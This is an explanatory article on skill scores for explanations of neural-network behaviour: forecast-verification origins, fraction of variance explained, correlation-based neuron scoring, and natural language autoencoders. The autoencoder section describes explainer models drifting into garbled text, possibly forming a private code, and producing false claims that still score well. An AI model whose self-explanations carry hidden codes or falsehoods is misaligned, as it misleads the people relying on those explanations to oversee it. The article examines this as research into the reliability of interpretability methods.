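# Baseline-normalised skill scores for explanations of model behaviour

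## What a skill score is and why a raw loss needs one

A skill score measures how well a set of predictions does compared with a trivial set. Meteorologists have long judged weather forecasts this way, and the same arithmetic applies to explanations of neural networks' behaviour. An explanation of a model's behaviour should help someone predict that behaviour, so researchers test explanations by collecting predictions and measuring their error.

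The error alone is a poor measure of how much an explanation helps, because some behaviours are easy to predict without one. Suppose a model answers "no" to 95% of the questions in a test set. Anyone who guesses "no" every time will be right 95% of the time, so readers who make 95% correct predictions after seeing an explanation may have learned nothing from it. A baseline-normalised skill score accounts for this by rescaling the error so that the trivial guess scores zero and the lowest error any predictor could reach scores one.

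### From an explanation to a raw loss

A test of this kind begins with a behaviour, the quantity that the explanation should predict. It may be a model's answer to a question, the probability of an answer, or the activation of a feature. A feature is a direction or unit inside a network that responds to some kind of input, such as text about tennis. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the first one's activations as a weighted sum of feature directions plus a constant. Only a few of the weights are above zero on any one input. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) gives the formula for the sum.

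A researcher, another model, or the model under study then writes an explanation of the behaviour. The simulator, which is a person or a model, reads the explanation and uses it to predict the behaviour on a set of test items. The term owes much to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 wrote explanations of single neurons in the older model GPT-2 and then simulated those neurons from the explanations. OpenAI's announcement of the same title put the number of neurons at 307,200, far too many for people to check one by one.

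In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of automated explanations for sparse-autoencoder features, the simulator is Google's Gemini Flash. It receives a description of a feature and several pieces of text, and returns numbers between 0 and 10 for how strongly the feature should activate. A simulator can also predict answers instead of activations. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked language models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and collected each model's answer and explanation. The simulator, which they call a predictor, was then given a second patient who differed from the first in at most two attributes, and predicted the model's answer. Humans can also act as simulators, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) ran its experiments with both people and language models.

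The last step compares each prediction with what the model did. The average error over the test items is the raw loss. Three ways of counting error cover most cases:

- Squared error is the square of the difference between the predicted value and the true one.
- Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the simulator gave to the answer the model produced.
- 0–1 error is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so that its average is the share of wrong predictions.

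Some studies report a correlation instead of a loss. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* does so for its simulations, and so does *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). A correlation shows whether predictions rise and fall with the behaviour, but not whether they are consistently too high or too low.

### The origin in forecast verification

A forecaster can have high raw accuracy and still do worse than someone who gives the same answer every time. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes a case that came to light in 1884. J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, had spent three months predicting whether conditions in each of 18 American districts favoured tornadoes, and 96.6% of his 2,803 forecasts were correct. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed to what he called a "serious fallacy". Tornadoes had occurred on only 51 of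 the 2,803 occasions, so a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

Finley's forecasts still had some value. He predicted a tornado 100 times and hit 28 of the 51 that came, while 100 random warnings would have hit about two. Gilbert's measure subtracts the hits expected by chance from the actual hits, then divides by the number of occasions on which a tornado was either forecast or observed, also minus the hits expected by chance. Finley scored 0.216 out of a maximum of 1. Gilbert attributed the excess over chance to "skill in inference", and Murphy leaves open whether this was the first use of "skill" in the verification literature.

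Later meteorologists mostly preferred a stronger baseline than chance, usually climatology, which predicts from the long-run record and ignores the current weather. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the example of the maximum temperature in Seattle on Independence Day, for which the climatological forecast is a smoothed version of the local record for 4 July. A forecaster shows skill by beating that forecast. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, which maintains a standard guide to these methods, explains the need for a baseline by noting that forecasts may be more accurate "simply because the weather is easier to forecast".

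The practice is still in use. *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* (2026) divides the squared error of a five-day forecast by the squared error of climatology, and points out that this division accounts for difficulty without a separate adjustment. A more predictable quantity has a better naive forecast, which is harder to beat.

### The formula

Written with losses, so that lower is better, the general skill score is

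S = (L_null − L_expl) / (L_null − L_best)

L_expl is the raw loss of the simulator that has read the explanation. L_null is the loss, on the same items, of the null predictor (or null), the trivial predictor that the explanation has to beat. L_best is the lowest loss any predictor could reach. The denominator is therefore the gap in loss between the trivial predictor and the best possible one, and S is the share of that gap that the explanation closes.

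A score of 1 means that the simulator predicts as well as possible. A score of 0 means that it does no better than the null, however small its raw loss. A negative score means that it does worse than the null, so a reader would do better to ignore the explanation and make the trivial guess. Scores have no fixed lower limit. If the best possible loss is zero, an explanation with ten times the null's loss scores −9.

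Finley's forecasts have negative skill when the loss is 0–1 error and the null is "never a tornado". Finley made 95 errors (72 false alarms and 23 missed tornadoes) and the null makes 51, so S = (51 − 95) / 51, or about −0.86. Gilbert's measure gave the same forecasts a positive score because it compares them with random warnings and does not count correct forecasts of "no tornado". A skill score therefore means little unless the reader knows which null and loss it uses.

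Explanations can also receive negative scores. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gave simulators a transcript of a model's behaviour and the model's explanation, then had them predict how the model would act if the input changed. It compared these predictions with those the same simulators made from the transcript alone. Explanations from models trained to explain themselves helped the weak simulators and hurt the strong ones, so the strong simulators' scores are negative when their own unaided predictions are the null. The study attributes the harm to explanations that were confident, specific and often wrong.

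In many applications the best loss is zero, and the formula simplifies to S = 1 − L_expl / L_null. If the loss is also squared error and the null always predicts the mean, S is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), the most common form in work on network internals. *Loss functions arising from the index of agreement* (2025) derives the same quantity as the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, and the Joint Working Group's guide calls it the "reduction of variance". A best loss of zero is an idealisation. According to *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026), only a forecaster with perfect foresight could issue the forecast that attains it. When a behaviour is partly random, the lowest attainable loss is above zero.

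The skill score does not depend on the units of the loss. Multiplying all three losses by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, does not affect the score because the change cancels in the fraction. Reversing every sign also cancels, so the score is the same whether it is computed from losses or rewards. Gneiting and Raftery use rewards, which a forecaster wants to make large, while most recent work prefers losses, which a forecaster wants to make small, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

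A reader should still check which score a paper gives to the baseline. *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* converts its error ratio to a score between 0 and 1, on which a forecast no better than climatology gets 0.5. A score of 0.45 on that scale would be worse than climatology, whereas on the scale above it would mean that the predictions had covered almost half the distance from the baseline to a perfect score.

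Gneiting and Raftery describe a drawback of normalising. Some losses, such as squared error on probabilities, are proper, meaning that a forecaster can expect the best result by reporting what she believes. A skill score built from a proper loss is generally not proper, so she can sometimes expect a slightly better score by reporting something other than what she believes. For squared error on yes-or-no events, Murphy showed in 1973 that this gain becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. The problem therefore mainly affects small test sets.

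In feature attribution, which assigns a model's output to parts of its input, "baseline" often means a reference input, such as the all-black image that Cui and Fan (2026) start from in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*. It can also mean the filler that replaces deleted pixels in the tests that Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) examine in *Back to the Baseline*. Neither the reference input nor the filler is a null predictor.

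Some research on explanations already uses skill scores. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate scientists who use neural networks, takes the formula from the verification literature and uses a uniformly random explanation as the reference. It applies the formula to ratings of explanation methods on properties such as sparseness, rather than to predictions of what a model will do.

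### Two behaviours and their explanations

A small invented example shows how far raw loss and skill can diverge. Behaviours A and B are each the probability that a model answers "yes", with four prompts per behaviour. A simulator reads a separate explanation of each behaviour and predicts the probabilities.

| Prompt | A: true | A: predicted | B: true | B: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
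| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Every prediction misses by 0.1 for A and by 0.02 for B, so the mean squared errors are 0.01 and 0.0004. On raw loss, B's explanation looks 25 times better.

Now let the null predict the mean of the true values on every prompt. For A the mean is 0.5, and the null misses by 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. Its mean squared error is 0.10, which is by definition the variance of the four values. For B the mean is 0.05, the misses are 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.03, and the variance is 0.0005. With a best loss of zero, the two skill scores are

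S_A = (0.10 − 0.01) / 0.10 = 0.90

S_B = (0.0005 − 0.0004) / 0.0005 = 0.20

The order has reversed. A's explanation removes nine tenths of the error that the mean leaves, and B's removes one fifth. The table shows that A's simulator separated the prompts that tend to produce a "yes" from those that do not. B's simulator got the two middle prompts the wrong way round, predicting 0.06 where the truth was 0.04 and 0.04 where it was 0.06. Its raw loss is tiny only because B hardly varies, so any guess near 0.05 has a small error. For A's skill to fall to B's 0.20, A's raw loss would have to rise to 0.08, which is 200 times B's.

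Suppose instead that B's explanation said only that the model seldom answers "yes", and that the simulator predicted 0.10 for every prompt. The mean squared error would be 0.003, still less than a third of A's, but the skill score would be (0.0005 − 0.003) / 0.0005 = −5. Ranking the two explanations by raw loss would favour one whose error is six times that of always predicting the mean over one that accounts for nearly everything A does.

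A change of units can also make raw losses misleading. If B's probabilities are written as percentages, its squared error becomes 4 and the null's becomes 5. B's raw loss goes from 25 times smaller than A's to 400 times larger, but its skill is still 0.20.

Gneiting and Raftery warn that raw forecast scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Otherwise, the scores mix up how predictable the situations are with how good the predictions are. This applies here because A and B are different sets of situations. B's predictions resemble the Joint Working Group's example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is accurate but tells people almost nothing. Someone who only needs B's probability to within 0.03 can safely use the simulator's figures, but the mean would work just as well, without any explanation of the model's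 behaviour.

This example uses four prompts to keep the arithmetic short. A real test would need far more, because skill scores are unstable on small samples, as the Joint Working Group cautions. The score of 0.90 is also not entirely due to what A's explanation says. A capable simulator may be able to predict much of the model's behaviour before reading the explanation, and a null that always predicts the mean credits the explanation with that accuracy too.

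## Computing the fraction of variance explained

For the fraction of variance explained (FVE), L_expl is the mean squared error (MSE) of the simulator's predictions, L_null is the variance of the behaviour and L_best is zero, so the general formula reduces to

FVE = 1 − MSE / variance

Behaviour A, with true probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, scored 0.90 on this measure.

### Why the null predicts the mean

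A null that ignores the input could repeat any number c. Under squared error the mean is the strongest choice, and the proof is short. Write ȳ for the mean of the true values y_i. The error on each item splits into two parts:

y_i − c = (y_i − ȳ) + (ȳ − c)

Squaring the right-hand side gives (y_i − ȳ)², plus (ȳ − c)², plus a cross term, 2(y_i − ȳ)(ȳ − c). The cross terms cancel in the average because deviations from a mean add up to zero. This leaves

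MSE of c = variance + (ȳ − c)²

The last term is zero when c equals the mean and positive otherwise. For behaviour A, the mean squared error is 0.10 for always predicting 0.5, 0.11 for always predicting 0.4, and 0.35 for always predicting zero. Using a constant with a larger error as the baseline raises the explanation's score. Against a baseline that always predicts zero, A's explanation would score 1 − 0.01/0.35, or 0.97.

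The proof relies on squared error. The best constant prediction under absolute error is the median, so a score based on absolute error needs the median as its null.

### Fitting the mean on separate data

A null that predicts the mean of the test items has an unfair advantage, because nobody could know that mean before seeing the answers. Suppose the behaviour has a long-run variance of σ² and the test has n independent items. The test mean has an expected loss of σ²(n − 1)/n, while the long-run mean has an expected loss of σ². With four items, the test mean's loss is 25% lower on average. A simulator that learned the exact long-run mean from an explanation and predicted it every time would have an expected loss a third above the null's, and a score of around −0.33. With 1,000 items, the test mean's loss is only 0.1% lower on average.

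Computing the mean on separate items and using it as c fixes this. The separate sample should be large, because sampling error in a mean of m items raises the null's expected loss to σ²(1 + 1/m). With 20 items, that loss is 5% too high.

The separate items must also resemble the test items. If the separate items had given a mean of 0.1 for behaviour A, the null's loss would be 0.10 + 0.16 = 0.26. A simulator that answered 0.5 to everything would then score 1 − 0.10/0.26, or 0.62, even though it doesn't distinguish between prompts. Meteorologists face the same problem when they take the null from historical records. Murphy and Epstein (1989) broke down a skill score of this kind in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification* and found an extra term for the gap between the historical mean and the mean of the test period.

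FVE is negative whenever the MSE exceeds the variance. The same quantity is usually called R² in regression. A least-squares regression with a constant term fits its data at least as well as the mean does, so its R² on those data cannot be negative. A simulator's predictions come from an explanation rather than a fit to the true values, so they can be worse than predicting the mean.

### Murphy's decomposition

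Predictions can lose skill in different ways, and a single FVE does not separate them. Murphy (1988), in *Skill Scores Based on the Mean Square Error and Their Relationships to the Correlation Coefficient*, gave a formula that does:

FVE = r² − (r − s_pred/s_true)² − (bias/s_true)²

Here r is the correlation between predictions and true values, s_pred and s_true are their standard deviations, and the bias is the mean prediction minus the mean true value.

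The derivation starts from the MSE, which equals the squared bias plus the variance of the errors. The variance of a difference between two quantities is s_pred² + s_true² − 2r·s_pred·s_true. Dividing everything by s_true² and subtracting from 1 gives

FVE = 2r·k − k² − (bias/s_true)², where k = s_pred/s_true

Since 2r·k − k² is the same as r² − (r − k)², Murphy's formula follows.

The first term, r², is the highest FVE these predictions could reach by multiplying them all by one number and adding another. The second term penalises predictions that vary too much or too little, and the third penalises predictions that are too high or too low on average.

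Behaviour A shows each penalty separately. Its s_true is √0.10, about 0.316. In every row of this table the squared correlation is 0.90.

| Predictions for A | r² | Spread penalty | Bias penalty | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 (original) | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
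| 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.90 | 3.60 | 0 | −2.70 |

The original predictions have a standard deviation of 0.3, so k is 0.3/0.316 = 0.949. This equals r, so the spread penalty is zero. Moving the predictions towards the middle, to 0.4 and 0.6, cuts k to 0.316, which makes the penalty (0.949 − 0.316)² = 0.40 and reduces the FVE to 0.50. Calculating the FVE directly gives the same answer. The errors are 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, so the MSE is 0.05 and the FVE is 1 − 0.05/0.10 = 0.50. Overconfident predictions of 0 and 1 happen to give the same FVE. Adding 0.1 to every original prediction doesn't change the spread but lowers the FVE by 0.1²/0.10 = 0.10.

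In the last row, the simulator's predictions tend to fall as the actual values rise. The signed correlation (r = −0.949) shows this error, but r² is still 0.90.

The spread penalty is zero only when k equals r, so the best predictions vary less than the behaviour unless the correlation is perfect. Less certain predictions should be closer to the mean. If a simulator has no bias but its predictions vary exactly as much as the behaviour does, k is 1 and FVE simplifies to 2r − 1. Such a simulator needs a correlation above 0.5 to do better than always predicting the mean. At a correlation of 0.3, its FVE is −0.40.

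Murphy measured the typical size of these terms on operational forecasts of rain probability and minimum temperature. The economists Mincer and Zarnowitz had already published a similar breakdown in 1969, which *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) restates. They split squared error into mean, slope and residual components. Dividing these by the variance of the true values gives Murphy's bias penalty, his spread penalty and 1 − r², respectively.

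Forecasters still compute the score in Murphy's form, and the climate-prediction package climpred includes it among its measures. The example in climpred's documentation removes the forecasts' bias before scoring them, and the resulting scores for sea-surface temperature are mostly above 0.8. This is a more favourable test than scoring the forecasts as issued, because their average level has already been corrected.

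### What correlation scores leave out

OpenAI's 2023 study of neurons in GPT-2 mainly used the correlation between simulated and true activations to score explanations. The released scoring code, *explanations.py*, returns this correlation as the preferred score, and R² is optional.

OpenAI had a practical reason for using correlation. The simulator predicted activations on a scale from 0 to 10, which a comment in the code calls "arbitrary", while the neuron's actual activations were on a different scale. Squared error between the two would mean little without first converting one scale to the other. Correlation needs no conversion because it ignores the level and spread of the predictions.

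For the same reason, it gives all but the last row of the table above the same score of 0.949. Murphy and Epstein concluded that a squared correlation measures potential rather than actual skill. Murphy (1995), in *The coefficients of correlation and determination as measures of performance*, returned to the aspects of forecasting performance that correlation ignores.

OpenAI reported more than 1,000 neurons with explanations that had correlation scores of at least 0.8, which it said accounted for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to an FVE of at most 0.64, and reaches that only if the predictions have the right level and spread. Squaring reduces lower scores by a larger proportion. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university seminar notes, give an average score of 0.147 for neurons in layer 10. An explanation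 with that score could have an FVE of at most about 0.02. OpenAI also searched for directions in the network that were easier to explain than single neurons. These averaged 0.718, which corresponds to an FVE of at most about 0.52.

Explanations that are too broad can also score well. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open tools for explaining features, describes a feature that activates on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If the explanation mentions only "stop", the simulator will predict an activation at every "stop" and can still get a high correlation.

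Suppose a text of 1,000 words contains "stop" 15 times, and the feature activates, with a value of 1, on 10 of them. A simulator that predicts 1 for every "stop" and 0 for every other word has a correlation of 0.81 with the true activations. It is wrong on 5 words, so its MSE is 5/1,000. The variance of the true activations is 0.0099, so its FVE is 0.49. Predicting 0.67 for each "stop", the average activation there, would raise the FVE to 0.66 but leave the correlation at 0.81.

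*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited OpenAI's explanations for the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 rated as best explained. It treated each explanation as a prediction of when the neuron would activate. The precision was 0.64, meaning that about a third of the predicted activations did not occur.

A correlation is also undefined when the simulator predicts the same value for every prompt, so the code returns no score. FVE still gives a usable score. A simulator that predicted zero on all four prompts of behaviour A would score 1 − 0.35/0.10 = −2.5.

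OpenAI also proposed a baseline-normalised score. As Atkinson and Feucht explain, it replaces a neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the model runs and measures how much the model's next-token predictions change. The score is 1 minus the ratio of this change to the change caused by fixing the neuron at its mean activation. This makes it a skill score with the mean as its baseline, although the loss is a distance between the model's outputs instead of an error in the activation. OpenAI mostly used correlation because running these replacements took a lot of compute and correlation seemed a reasonable proxy.

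Researchers still use correlation. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, 2026) estimates it from crowd workers' judgements of whether an explanation fits each input. About $2.20 per neuron-explanation pair paid for three raters on each of 180 inputs, with an expected error in the correlation of 20% to 25%.

Correlation is adequate for checking only whether predictions rise and fall with the behaviour. Anyone who needs the predicted values themselves should fit the conversion from the simulator's scale on separate items, then compute FVE on the test items. The conversion will correct a wrong level or spread, and even a reversed sign, so the score after conversion partly reflects the data used for fitting. If the simulator's scale has the same units as the behaviour, reporting FVE before and after the conversion shows how much the fitting contributed.

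### Several definitions for vectors

Some explanations have to predict a whole vector, such as the state of one layer of a network. Squared error is then the squared distance between the true vector x and the prediction x̂, and the null predicts the mean vector x̄. The natural extension of FVE divides total error by total variance:

FVE_total = 1 − (sum of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (sum of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Some software instead computes a ratio for each sample and then averages the ratios:

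FVE_ratio = 1 − average of (‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x − x̄‖²)

Stefan Heimersheim, a researcher at Apollo Research, pointed out the discrepancy after it had misled him. He found that SAELens, a library for sparse autoencoders, and SAEBench, a benchmark for them, averaged the ratios. He prefers the total version, which divides the variance of the residuals by the variance of the data. He could not find a natural quantity corresponding to the averaged ratio, and noted that it gives more weight to samples close to the mean.

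Two samples are enough to show the effect. Let the mean vector, computed on separate data, be (0, 0).

| Sample | True vector | Prediction | Squared error | Squared distance from mean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 0) | (9, 0) | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The total error is 2 and the total variance is 101, so FVE_total is 0.98. The average ratio is 0.505, so FVE_ratio is 0.495. Both samples have the same error, but the prediction for sample 2 is no better than the null's, and averaging the ratios gives that sample half the weight. If the second prediction were (0, −1), its ratio would be 4, and FVE_total would fall only to 0.95 while FVE_ratio would fall to about −1.

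A third definition computes FVE separately for each dimension of the vector and averages the results, so a dimension that hardly varies counts as much as one that varies a lot. In the table, the two dimensions score 0.99 and 0, which again average to 0.495. The agreement with FVE_ratio is a coincidence of this example, in which each sample lies along one axis.

Heimersheim tested whether sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations better than a much simpler method, K-means clustering, which replaces each activation with the centre of its nearest cluster. His first comparison used the total definition for the clusters but took the autoencoders' scores from a source that averaged ratios. Clustering seemed to explain up to 90% of the variance, a level that only autoencoders with more than 100 active features per input could match. When he used one definition for both, clustering explained 72%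 to 87%, about as much as basic autoencoders and less than better ones. He then considered the result no evidence either way on whether autoencoders find real structure.

He had also forgotten to subtract the mean when he computed the variance. This omission made the null a vector of zeros, which is a weaker baseline than the mean. Correcting it lowered the clusters' scores by 3 to 8 percentage points, in one case from 0.80 to 0.72.

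Using the total ratio instead of the averaged ratio may not change a ranking. Heimersheim found that the two versions of the unexplained fraction were roughly proportional across a set of autoencoders, although the proportion differed between two layers of the same network. He expects them to diverge when a method does systematically better or worse on samples near the mean. Comparing scores within one layer is therefore fairly safe if every score uses the same definition, but mixing definitions can create a spurious difference. Averaging over several behaviours requires a similar choice between pooling errors and averaging scores.

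### Natural language autoencoders

FVE for vectors has become a way of scoring free text about what a network represents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, presented a method developed at Anthropic that turns an activation into a paragraph and then tries to recover the activation from the paragraph alone. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the language model under study:

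- The activation verbalizer receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes an explanation of it.
- The activation reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, reads the explanation and outputs a predicted activation.

The reconstructor is the simulator here, and the activation is the behaviour it predicts. The loss is the squared distance between the true and predicted activation vectors. The two parts learn together, the reconstructor by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, which rewards explanations that lead to a small error.

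FVE is 1 minus this loss divided by the expected squared distance of activations from their mean, so it follows the total definition. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to length 1, so the score measures how well the text conveys an activation's direction and ignores its original length. The scaling also simplifies the variance to 1 − ‖x̄‖², where x̄ is the mean of the scaled activations. If x̄ had a length of 0.8, the variance would be 0.36, and a loss of 0.108 would give an FVE of 0.70. With a null that predicted zeros, the same loss would give a score of 0.89.

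Without preparation, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a model would be thinking about at the end of each one. They trained both parts of the NLA on these descriptions before reinforcement learning. This warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised the FVE of the NLAs in the study to between 0.6 and 0.8. The NLA for Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, went from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

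The final value should be read against the warm start. Claude never saw the activations, so the warm start measures how much a reconstructor can recover when the verbalizer has only learned to imitate guesses based on the text. Using the warm start instead of the mean as the null would lower the Gemma result from 0.71 to (0.71 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or 0.53.

FVE also did not track usefulness across models. Throughout training, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models, yet it did best on four of five tests of whether its explanations contained information that the researchers knew to be present. The models and training budgets differed, so this comparison is rough. Within each training run, scores on these tests rose with FVE.

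### Whether the text is true

The training objective does not require the text to be true or even readable. In early runs without the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some verbalizers drift into garbled text while FVE kept rising. The verbalizer and reconstructor can in principle develop a private code, because the reconstructor learns whatever relation holds between the verbalizer's words and the activations. A person acting as the simulator would read the same words in their ordinary sense and might learn something false.

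The Anthropic researchers tested for such a code by rewriting the explanations. Paraphrasing them, translating them into French or shuffling their bullet points lowered FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor was not relying on exact wording or order. Shortening them to a few sentences lowered FVE much more, but shortening also removes information. These tests cannot rule out a code made of false statements. If a verbalizer always described texts about weaving as texts about fishing, a paraphrase or translation would still mention fishing, and the reconstructor would still recover the right activation.

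The explanations often contained false claims about the input text, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while FVE rose. For example, the verbalizer's explanation for a passage on Korean historical records included the name of a source that the passage did not mention. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy for identifying individual false claims.

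In 2026, other researchers tested how much the explanations depend on Claude's initial descriptions. They used Anthropic's released code to train NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only the descriptions. Their unmodified NLA reached an FVE of 0.70. Anthropic's version, which used five times as many documents, reached 0.75.

In one experiment, researchers added the same irrelevant sentence to every description: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably repeated it. Reinforcement learning removed it from every explanation within 100 steps, about 12% of the run. A sentence that is the same for every activation cannot help the reconstructor tell activations apart, and it takes up space in an explanation limited to 150 tokens. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into its descriptions. Mentions of Carthage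 lasted only a little longer, falling to 9% of explanations after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200.

These results are reassuring about irrelevant text, which the pressure to reconstruct removes, but the results for false text were different. In another experiment, the researchers told Claude to make every statement about the passage false. For a notice about a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the claims in the trained verbalizers' explanations of 1,000 new texts.

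| Initial descriptions | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Claims true of the text after warm start | Claims true of the text at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended 0.02 apart in FVE, although one made about ten times as many true claims as the other. In the ordinary run, the share of true claims fell by almost two thirds while FVE rose. This is worse than what Anthropic found on its own models, where the share stayed flat.

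The researchers suggest two explanations for the high FVE of false text. The first is that a few true details may contain most of the information. Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly even when told to write falsehoods, and an NLA whose initial descriptions covered only the end of the passage reached an FVE of 0.67. The second is that the false claims may vary systematically with the passage, which would let the reconstructor learn to decode them.

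The experiment used one small model and little training data, so its figures may not apply to larger models. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 was more truthful. About 64% of its claims about themes, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details were true of the text. Its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of either Qwen NLA, so a higher FVE again did not correspond to more truthful text.

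A high FVE shows that the text carries information about the activation that its trained reader can use. It doesn't show that a person can use that information, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer some separate evidence that a person can. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. They also advise readers to trust broad themes over details, and to give more weight to claims that recur in the explanations of neighbouring words, because those claims were more often true. They could check that advice only on claims about the input text, since nobody has an independent record of what the model was thinking.

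## Scoring predictions of answers and probabilities

FVE suits behaviours measured on a scale, such as activations. When the behaviour is an answer, the simulator can predict a single answer or assign a probability to each possible answer. Accuracy measures how often the single-answer predictions are right. The Brier score and log loss measure the error of the probabilities. Each loss has its own null.

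### Three losses and their nulls

A null that ignores the input makes the same prediction for every item, and the best such prediction depends on the loss. In this table, π is the base rate, the share of items on which the model answers "yes", and "yes" is the more common answer. The simulator assigns probability p to "yes", and x is 1 if the model answers "yes" and 0 if it answers "no".

| Loss | Loss on one item | Best constant prediction | Null's average loss |
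|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 error | 1 if wrong, 0 if right | The majority answer | 1 − π |
| Brier score | (p − x)² | π | π(1 − π) |
| Log loss | −ln p for "yes", −ln(1 − p) for "no" | π | H(π) |

H(π) = −π ln π − (1 − π) ln(1 − π) is the entropy of the base rate. It is highest when the two answers are equally common and zero when the model always gives the same answer. The log loss is measured in nats because the logarithms are natural, and one bit is 0.693 nats.

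With a best loss of zero, the three skill scores are

S_accuracy = 1 − (share of wrong predictions) / (1 − π)

S_Brier = 1 − (Brier score) / (π(1 − π))

S_log = 1 − (log loss) / H(π)

The Brier score is the mean squared error of the probabilities, and π(1 − π) is the variance of answers coded as 1 and 0. The Brier skill score is therefore FVE applied to yes-or-no answers.

Predicting a constant probability q other than the base rate π gives a higher loss than predicting π. The Brier score is π(1 − π) + (q − π)², by the same algebra that showed the mean is the best constant for FVE. The log loss is H(π) plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, π ln(π/q) + (1 − π) ln((1 − π)/(1 − q)), which is zero only when q equals π.

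### One set of predictions against two nulls

Suppose a model answers "yes" on 95 of 100 inputs, and a simulator given an explanation predicts 93 of the 100 answers correctly. The simulator's error is 0.07. A coin flip has an expected error of 0.50, so the simulator's skill against a coin flip is 1 − 0.07/0.50, or 0.86. Always predicting "yes" has an error of 0.05, so the simulator's skill against that baseline is 1 − 0.07/0.05, or −0.40. Always predicting "yes" has a skill of 0.90 against the coin flip, which is higher than the simulator's 0.86.

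Now suppose that the simulator also gave probabilities. On 90 inputs it put the probability of "yes" at 0.95, and the model answered "yes" to 89 of them. On the other ten it put the probability at 0.40, and the model answered "yes" to six. Counting the likelier answer as the prediction gives 89 + 4 = 93 correct, as before. The log loss is

(89 × 0.051 + 1 × 2.996 + 6 × 0.916 + 4 × 0.511) / 100 ≈ 0.15 nats

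A uniform guess, which gives each answer a probability of 0.5, has a log loss of 0.693 nats. The entropy of the base rate is 0.199 nats.

| Loss | With the explanation | Coin flip or uniform guess | Skill | Majority answer or base rate | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 error | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.05 | −0.40 |
| Brier score | 0.039 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.0475 | 0.17 |
| Log loss | 0.15 | 0.693 | 0.78 | 0.199 | 0.24 |

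Most of the 0.78 comes from knowing that the model usually answers "yes". Someone who read nothing and always gave "yes" a probability of 0.95 would score 0.71 against the uniform guess.

### Why accuracy and log loss can disagree

For the same predictions, the simulator's skill against the constant null is negative on accuracy but positive on log loss. Accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 each probability falls. On the ten doubtful inputs, the simulator leaned towards "no" and was wrong six times, whereas "always yes" was wrong four times.

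Log loss also rewards the warning. On the four doubtful inputs where the model answered "no", the base-rate null had given that answer a probability of only 0.05, for a loss of 3.00 nats each. The simulator had given it 0.60, for a loss of 0.51 nats each, so its total loss on these four is 9.9 nats lower. On the other six doubtful inputs, the simulator's lower probability for "yes" makes its total loss 5.2 nats higher than the null's. The two made identical predictions on the remaining 90 inputs, so the simulator's overall loss is 4.7 nats lower. A reader can learn something from this explanation about where the model might depart from its usual answer, even though always predicting "yes" would be correct more often.

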